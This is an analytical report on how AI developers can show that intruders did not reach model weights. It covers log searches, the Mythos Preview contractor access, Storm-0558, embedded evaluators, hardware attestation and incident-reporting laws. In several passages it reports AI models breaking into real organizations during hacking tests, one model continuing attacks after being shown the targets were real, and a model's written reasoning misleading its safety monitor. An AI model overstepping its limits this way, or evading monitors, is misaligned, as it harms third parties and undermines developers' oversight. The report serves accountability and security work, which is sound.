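The initial estimate of how likely it is that intruders reached the developer's own systems matters as much as the logs. For the contractors who reached Mythos Preview, that likelihood was probably well below 10%, because they had a key for sending requests but no known means of logging in to a server. Even a mediocre search that found nothing would then leave little to worry about. A developer that learns a foreign intelligence agency has been inside its office network should start with a much higher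 estimate, and the same search result would still leave serious cause for concern.

The calculation assumes that the search raises no false alarms, or that investigators can rule them out. More importantly, it assumes that intruders are no better than average at avoiding the logs, but a skilled intruder may look for and use an unlogged path.

Suppose half of the 100 intruders are careless, and a search of the logs finds 80% of them. The other half are careful, and the search finds only 10%. It then misses 10 careless intruders and 45 careful ones, so the chance of an intrusion after a clean search is 55 in 955, or about 5.8%. Careful intruders make up 82% of those missed. A clean search therefore mainly rules out careless intruders, and gives less reassurance about the careful ones, who most worry a developer with valuable weights.

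Checking a second kind of record helps if it misses intrusions for different reasons than the first. If a count of outgoing data would catch half of the 20 intrusions that the first search missed, and it also finds nothing, the chance of an undetected intrusion falls from 2.2% to about 1.1%. The drop is smaller if an intruder who evades the search can also evade the count.

Developers rarely know *d*, the probability that their investigators would detect a real intrusion, but they can estimate it by hiring people to break in and asking investigators who don't know the details to find the traces. Ten rehearsals give only a rough estimate. If investigators detect eight of the ten break-ins, *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If the chance of a real intrusion was 10% before an investigation that found nothing, the remaining chance could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 6%.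 The rehearsals also have to include attackers who know which activity the company doesn't log.

### Eleven months of missing alerts

The biological filters that were missing when contractors reached Mythos Preview had been off across Anthropic's human feedback platforms since May 2025. By April 2026, people on those platforms had produced roughly 133 million exchanges without them. The Next Web traces this to a flag on the traffic that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The flag stopped the filters from blocking anything and from recording what they would have blocked. Anyone who checked the alerts during those eleven months would have seen none from these platforms, whether or not people had asked dangerous questions.

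Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent and look for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get a model to misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or harmful purposes.

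This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the platforms openly for weapons work over a long period. Anyone who did would have sent many messages, giving Sonnet 5 many chances to flag one. Anthropic also argues that most of the conversations were too short to help much with a weapon.

The evidence is weaker for red-teamers. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. If they worked as a red-teamer, their questions would have been among the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts and would have looked much like their colleagues' work. Staff read fewer than a tenth of those transcripts. If staff read 30 at random and found nothing bad, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be bad, at the 95% confidence level.

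Red-teaming could also help measure how much the search missed. Red-teamers on biological assignments were trying to get dangerous answers, so Anthropic could check what share of their attempts Sonnet 5 flagged. Real attackers might phrase requests more carefully, so Sonnet 5 would probably flag no more than that share of their attempts. Without a figure like this, an outsider can't tell whether the 1,197 flagged transcripts are nearly all of the dangerous ones or a small part of them.

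The review wasn't designed to detect an intrusion into Anthropic's servers. Nor would it have noticed a contractor who saved harmless-looking answers for distillation.

In an earlier Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off, Anthropic rated the risk as very low. It hadn't counted the human feedback platforms among the places where something could go wrong. In August it raised its rating of the February risk to low and said the discovery made it more likely that there were other, similar problems it didn't know about. That conclusion is right, because missing the fault for eleven months showed that Anthropic notices fewer faults than it had thought.

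### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic found the break-ins from its hacking exercises only by reviewing old records. It began the review on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, and it made them public on July 30. The two affected organizations it had been able to reach by then hadn't noticed anything, so their silence before July wasn't evidence that there had been no break-ins.

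The search had missed a fourth incident, a break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agent overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that had also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting files for METR, and found the break-in there.

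The first search covered 141,006 runs, but the missing transcripts weren't among them. Readers can't tell whether a search was complete from the number of records searched, however large, unless they also know how many records existed and how the company made sure it had all of them. Ideally, a developer would count its test runs from a separate source, such as the machines' billing records, and check that it had a transcript for each.

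Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is much stronger evidence than the first search provided. Finding all four known incidents is also a useful check, but four is a small sample, and a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5^4). The people who designed the search also knew about these four. The first scan could have missed an incident that left no address or similar sign in the transcript, and Claude would then never have read that transcript.

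Anthropic also found that a model's written reasoning could easily mislead one of its monitors. During the Mythos 5 break-in, the model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. Human investigators face a similar problem when the only account of an incident comes from the person they are investigating, as with Bloomberg's source.

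Outsiders may be the ones who make a company's own incidents public. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems in May (Willison, 2026). RubyGems is a service that distributes software for the Ruby programming language. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the attack.

### Evidence beyond transcripts

In August 2026, US Representative Casar and 21 colleagues sent Anthropic questions about the first three incidents (Casar, 2026). They asked, "on what basis do you assure that no comparable incident remains undiscovered?" They also challenged Anthropic's explanation that the models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. The published evidence for this explanation was what the models had written in the transcripts, but Anthropic's own research had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behavior. The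 representatives asked whether Anthropic had any other evidence, such as measurements of the model's internal activity or repeat runs with altered conditions.

In September Anthropic published tests of both kinds and withdrew much of its earlier explanation. In the Mythos 5 case, the model kept attacking in repeat runs even when Anthropic made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic said it should not have relied only on what the models had written to make such strong claims about their beliefs. The transcripts hadn't changed since July, but Anthropic changed its conclusion because of the other evidence.

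On September 2 Casar wrote again, calling Anthropic's reply insufficient. He asked whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones, whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, and who was responsible for reading them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

Network logs matter because they come from equipment separate from the machine being investigated. A transcript contains what a model wrote and the results its tools returned, while a network log lists the connections its machine made, regardless of what the model wrote. A human intruder can stop a server from recording his commands, but the network equipment carrying the server's traffic still counts the data going out. If he has taken over that equipment too, the company will need a record from somewhere else, such as its internet provider.

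Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It has been expanding the records it gets directly from its machines, and its compute clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. Its longer-term goal, which it calls "eyes on everything," is to collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI analyze them, according to the Risk Report as quoted by thezvi. The agent that deleted the jobs shows that Anthropic hadn't yet reached this goal. When the Risk Report came out, monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive machines.

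### Storm-0558

A company can be certain that an intruder stole something and still find no trace of the theft. This happened to Microsoft in 2023, when a Chinese espionage group it calls Storm-0558 (unrelated to Storm-2139, the image-generating group) read the email of senior US officials.

When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft's identity system issues a *token*, which the mail servers accept as proof of the user's identity. The system signs each token with a secret key so that the servers can tell it is genuine. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the mail servers checked tokens let Storm-0558 use it to open business and government accounts as well. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but hadn't done so.

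The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US government and industry experts, counted 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals among the victims. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. In June 2023 its security staff noticed an alert from "Big Yellow Taxi," a rule they had written for a log of mailbox access. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but they investigated. The department had the log only because it paid for a premium license. Customers on cheaper plans didn't get it, so they could have searched all their records and honestly reported no evidence of access, even if intruders had read their mail.

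Once Microsoft realized somebody was signing tokens with its key, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had been stolen. They ranged from an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had occurred, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened again. Nine months later the investigation was still under way.

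Microsoft found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system. This was little reassurance, because the forged tokens proved that the intruders had somehow obtained the key. The board also noted that the intruders might have taken other keys and sensitive data, and that nobody had established whether they did.

Short log retention made the investigation harder. Microsoft gave May 15 as the start of the email intrusion, but the board heard that the intrusion could have begun earlier. Logs were normally kept for only 30 days, and the State Department raised the alarm on June 16, about a month after the published date. The key theft may have been much older. Microsoft suspected a connection with a 2021 intrusion, in which the same group used an engineer's compromised device to get into its corporate network, but it had no specific evidence.

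On September 6, 2023, Microsoft said publicly that the group had most likely found the key in a crash dump (a file that a computer saves when its software fails) during the 2021 intrusion. Microsoft realized soon afterward that this was inaccurate, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board so in November but didn't correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* confirms that the public record still doesn't show how the group obtained the key.

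Microsoft had better evidence that it had ended the access. After it canceled the key, the group almost immediately began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes. Intruders who still had a working key would have had little reason to do that. Evidence from an intruder's behavior doesn't depend on the victim's logs, but a developer can't count on getting it.

### OpenAI's 2023 breach

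In July 2024, The New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. According to the newspaper's sources, he didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the hack in April 2023 but decided not to tell the public, reasoning that the hacker hadn't stolen information about customers or partners. They also believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security and didn't inform the FBI.

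The reasoning about customers is understandable, since customers whose data is safe don't need to act. The belief about the hacker is harder for outsiders to assess. Intelligence agencies sometimes use private hackers, and the FBI might have known more about this one than OpenAI did. For over a year, the public also couldn't tell whether nothing had happened or something had happened that the company judged minor. If a developer discloses only the incidents it considers serious, its silence depends on its judgment as well as its security.

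### What developers can reasonably hold back

Developers have good reasons to say little at first. They don't yet know what happened, and customers and affected companies need a warning before the investigation is finished. Anthropic published the results of its July search a week after starting it. If it had waited until it found the fourth incident, the public would have learned of the first three more than a month later than it did. Anthropic said its July post reflected its current understanding and might change. It had to correct even its September assessment the next day, because it had misstated how long a malicious software package was available and how many systems one model had entered.

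A provisional statement is useful only if the company corrects it when it turns out to be wrong. Microsoft could reasonably publish a theory about the crash dump in September 2023 if it labeled it as a theory, but it had no good reason to leave the statement uncorrected for months after telling the board it was inaccurate. In the meantime, customers could think they knew how the theft had happened and which weakness to look for in their own systems.

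Publishing full details about logs also helps attackers. If a developer says that it can't monitor a particular group of machines, intruders can target those machines. Anthropic described certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted version of its Risk Report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. rud.is called this a reasonable decision that still left a notable gap in transparency.

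But secrecy also protects a developer from criticism. Casar objected that while Anthropic withheld the logs, nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic published one transcript but said it couldn't release most of them without exposing the organizations its models had attacked.

A developer can usually publish the information readers need without giving attackers much help. It can publish the dates of a search, the kinds of records it covered and the overall success rate in rehearsals, which are of little use to an intruder. It can withhold the names of unmonitored machines and the exact rules that trigger an alarm, which would help an intruder a great deal and which readers don't need. If details are too dangerous to publish, an outside auditor can review them in confidence.

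### A statement readers could rely on

A reliable statement would let a reader estimate both numbers in the calculation above, the chance of an intrusion before the search and the share of intrusions it would reveal. It would include:

- what the intruder is known to have had, such as a key for sending requests or an administrator's account
- which systems the search covered and which it left out, including vendors, cloud partners and office software
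- the dates searched, and whether complete records survive for that whole period
- which kinds of records investigators used, and whether the intruder could have altered them
- how often the same kind of search has found planted intrusions, including ones by people trying to avoid the logs
- what remains unknown, and when the company will next report

In place of "we have no evidence that our systems were affected," a developer in Anthropic's position in April might then have written something like this, with invented details:

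"The contractors had a key that could send requests to our models. We tested whether it could be used to log in to any server, and it could not. We searched login, deployment and outgoing-traffic records for every machine that holds weights, from March 1 to April 22, and found no access by the contractors or anyone using their accounts. Those records are stored where the machines' administrators can't change them. In ten rehearsals this year, the same kind of search found eight intruders. We haven't yet examined our cloud partners' records but will report on them by May 15."

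## Who outside the company can check the claim?

When a developer says that intruders never got past an endpoint, nearly all the evidence is in its own records. Outsiders can still check parts of the claim. Auditors examine the company's controls, hired investigators look into particular incidents, and authorized hackers try to break in. Since autumn 2026, a few evaluators have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Some hardware lets outsiders verify what software a server is running, and governments can require companies to report certain incidents.

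### Security certificates

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the two security credentials that business customers most often ask for, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm compares a company's controls with criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type II report assesses whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages security risks. A certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

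Suppose a SOC 2 auditor is checking whether managers approved every account on the model servers. The company lists 5,000 accounts, and the auditor picks 25 and asks for the approvals. If 1% of the accounts lack approval, there is a 78% chance that the sample includes none of those accounts (0.99^25). The sample is enough to show that the company generally follows its own rules, but it can easily miss the single unapproved account that an intruder would need.

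The company also decides which systems the report describes, so it may leave out a vendor's platform or a research cluster. An intruder can also get in even when a control works as described. For example, an auditor who checked that a gateway rejected callers without a key would have passed a gateway that let any key holder use Mythos Preview.

Certificates are more useful for judging how much to trust a log search. If an auditor confirms that a company keeps login records for a year and that server administrators can't change them, a search of those records that finds no unauthorized access is stronger evidence that none occurred. But companies usually show SOC 2 reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential.

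### Hired investigators

An investigator starts from a suspected intrusion and follows one account or machine through the records. This finds more than an audit does, but the company chooses the investigator and agrees on the scope of the work. The company often hires the investigator through its lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege can keep the findings confidential. The public then sees only what the company decides to publish.

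OpenAI relied on such an investigation after one of its models attacked a real website during a hacking test. The test's fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a misconfiguration had connected the test to the internet. Based on work by the security company Irregular, OpenAI reported that the model had also found and used credentials for the site. Irregular had run the test environment in Anthropic's similar incidents. If it also ran this one, it was investigating its own mistake. It would have known the system well but had a reason to find that the damage was small.

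In August 2026, Anthropic said it planned to have METR independently review its summer incidents, alongside Anthropic's own analysis. A second reviewer helps most when it collects its own evidence.

A government panel can be more independent than either. The Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, but its repeated requests got Microsoft to correct its account of the Storm-0558 theft. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

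### Hired and volunteer hackers

In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break in. In a bug bounty program, it invites anyone to try, and pays for the flaws they report. A successful attempt proves that there was a way in, as Cathedral's did for some of Anthropic's office systems.

A failed attempt to break in proves much less than a successful one. The testers may have had two weeks and orders to stay away from the servers that hold the weights, while a spy has years and no such limits. A bounty hunter who finds a serious flaw may sell it to someone who pays more than the company does. A company that reports "no critical findings" should therefore say who did the testing, how long they had and what they were allowed to attack.

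Anthropic's page of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy lists October 2024 plans to hire outside teams to simulate attacks by insiders and through software suppliers, and to plant decoys, including fake model weights. The plans were non-binding, and the page doesn't include any results.

Companies can also publish what outsiders find. OpenAI (2025) adds vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its products to the public CVE list, the standard catalog of software flaws. Customers can learn from an entry that a flaw existed, but finding out whether somebody used it before the researcher did still requires searching the company's logs.

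### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks.

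A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for examining AI behavior, and Goodfire analyzes models' internal workings.

| Evaluator | Company | Subject | Team or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and how safeguards work in practice | Six people |
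| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | Not announced |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Six people, four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not announced |

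Neither company has said publicly that its evaluators may search security logs, but Anthropic's terms come closer to allowing it. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR, says that Anthropic excludes a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic encourages staff to share everything else as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Login and network records aren't among the listed exclusions, so METR could probably ask for them.

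Two of the exclusions could still block an inquiry into an intrusion. Request records contain customers' prompts, and the investigation's findings may be privileged if Anthropic's lawyers commissioned it.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on the assessment. The assessments concern how models behave. The closest any of them comes to examining an intrusion is in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which includes the question of whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use. But records of what a model did won't necessarily show that a stranger logged in to the server running it.

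Anthropic and OpenAI keep some power over what evaluators publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. METR may say what access it had and whether it thinks a redaction was justified. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

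Redaction can limit what readers outside the company can check. METR recently spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore knew that evidence was missing but had to trust METR's judgment about what it meant.

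There is some reason to trust it. For an October review of another part of the Risk Report, METR read the unredacted version, which included past examples of worrying behavior and how Anthropic's monitors had responded. According to 春夏冬, this led METR to think the monitors were weaker than the public version suggested. METR published that conclusion under older terms that would have let Anthropic block it. It also recommended testing the monitoring system end to end with simulated attacks, which would help measure how often Anthropic would notice a real one.

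*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR itself discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week study, which removes one conflict of interest but does not address these ties.

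The comparison with bank examiners is weak on the same point, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, while Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR. OpenAI's pilot is weaker than Anthropic's arrangement. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

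Another difficulty, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that an outsider could verify or falsify, so talk of auditing them is premature. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Claims about intrusions are easier to check, because an unauthorized account either opened a weight file or didn't, and companies have investigated break-ins for decades. A developer could already claim, for example, that no account outside a given list opened any weight file in April, and let METR test that claim.

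METR would probably want help reconstructing a break-in, which takes different skills from testing models, its specialty. Attackers can also try to get in through evaluators. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. Anthropic keeps the work of the six embedded staff separate from the rest of METR, partly to limit what a leak could reveal.

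### Proof from the hardware

Remote attestation lets an outsider check one fact about a server without trusting the company's records. It works like this:

1. **Measuring.** As the machine starts, protected hardware runs each piece of software through a *hash function*, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The hardware combines the fingerprints into a running value *r*, updating it before each piece of software *x* starts: new *r* = H(old *r*, H(*x*)), where H is the hash function. A program that starts later can't erase its own trace, because it can only add to *r*.
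2. **Signing.** The outsider sends a random number. The hardware signs *r* together with that number, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old statement.
3. **Checking the signature.** The outsider uses the chipmaker's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the statement.
4. **Comparing.** The outsider looks up *r* in a published record of approved software. If it isn't there, the machine is running something else.

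Apple built a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple adds the measurements of each software release to a public log that it can't edit afterward. The phone encrypts its request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to inspect, and has offered up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

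The software on these servers has no remote login for administrators. This gives Apple better evidence about whether anyone logged in than a search of login records could. A researcher can inspect the software to confirm that it has no such function, and the phone can verify that the server is running that software.

A developer of restricted models could make a similar claim about its weights by running them only under software with no function for copying them out. Inference code is commercially valuable, so the developer might not want to publish it. An auditor could read the code in private, build the program from it and publish the program's fingerprint. Customers' programs could then check every server against that fingerprint. But engineers couldn't log in to repair a server, and they couldn't install an urgent fix until the auditor had approved the new version.

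Attestation can still fail if somebody tampers with the hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel's and AMD's protected hardware and could forge statements that looked genuine. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider's technician has. Apple tries to prevent such tampering by photographing each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and by having an outside observer monitor later checks.

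Flaws in approved software are a more common problem, and the intruder at NEAR AI used one. Attestation also doesn't help when the caller has a valid key. In the Mythos Preview case, attestation could have confirmed that all the software on the servers was genuine while the contractors queried the model.

An attestation statement covers only the machine that produced it. If a backup of the weights is on an ordinary storage server, it could still be stolen even if every inference server passes attestation. To support a claim about a whole month, a developer would need a complete list of the machines that held weights during that month and a statement from each one every time it started.

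### What developers must report

Unlike evaluators, governments can demand information from developers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission, which has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, is on paper the strongest outside checker a developer faces. It can demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and ask for access that includes source code.

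Whether a developer must report an incident at all depends on definitions. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

People who use a restricted model without permission to build simple websites cause none of these.

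The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code asks developers to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and to protect unreleased weights. It also gives them five days to file a first report on a "serious cybersecurity breach," which includes the exfiltration of weights. A developer could argue that the misuse of a key isn't serious if nobody reached a server, but a regulator could answer that it is serious when the key gives access to a model the developer considers too dangerous to sell.

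California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. One kind of incident is "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model "that results in death or bodily injury." This category excludes unauthorized queries, which don't give access to the weights, and thefts of weights that injure no one. The other kinds involve harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

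New York's legislature passed a broader definition in its RAISE Act in June 2025. It listed "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a reportable incident if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports.

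| Rule | Outsiders only queried the model | Outsiders copied the weights but hurt nobody |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's own definition | No report | Probably no report |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguable | Report within five days |
| California's SB 53 | No report | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Report if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Probably report |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Probably no report | Probably no report |

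The Mythos Preview case would have been the hardest to dismiss under New York's original wording. Contractors used a model that could write working exploits and had its biological filters off. Anthropic could have argued that its review found no clearly concerning misuse, so the incident hadn't demonstrated any increase in risk. The outcome would have depended on how much evidence "demonstrable" required.

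SB 53 provides another check by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages it, with penalties of up to $1 million. A company that falsely said its weights were safe could break that rule even if the theft itself wasn't reportable. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that honestly reported "no evidence" of theft after a poor search might be exempt.

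Lawmakers had a practical reason to leave out most unauthorized use. Thieves misuse AI keys every day, so a rule covering every stolen key would overwhelm a small state office with reports about inflated bills. A narrower rule could cover only models that developers have withheld from general sale because of what the models can do. Few models would qualify, and their developers already keep lists of who may use them, so the extra work would be small. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to tell a regulator about the contractors within days or weeks of the tip in April. Instead, it made the details public in August, in its Risk Report.
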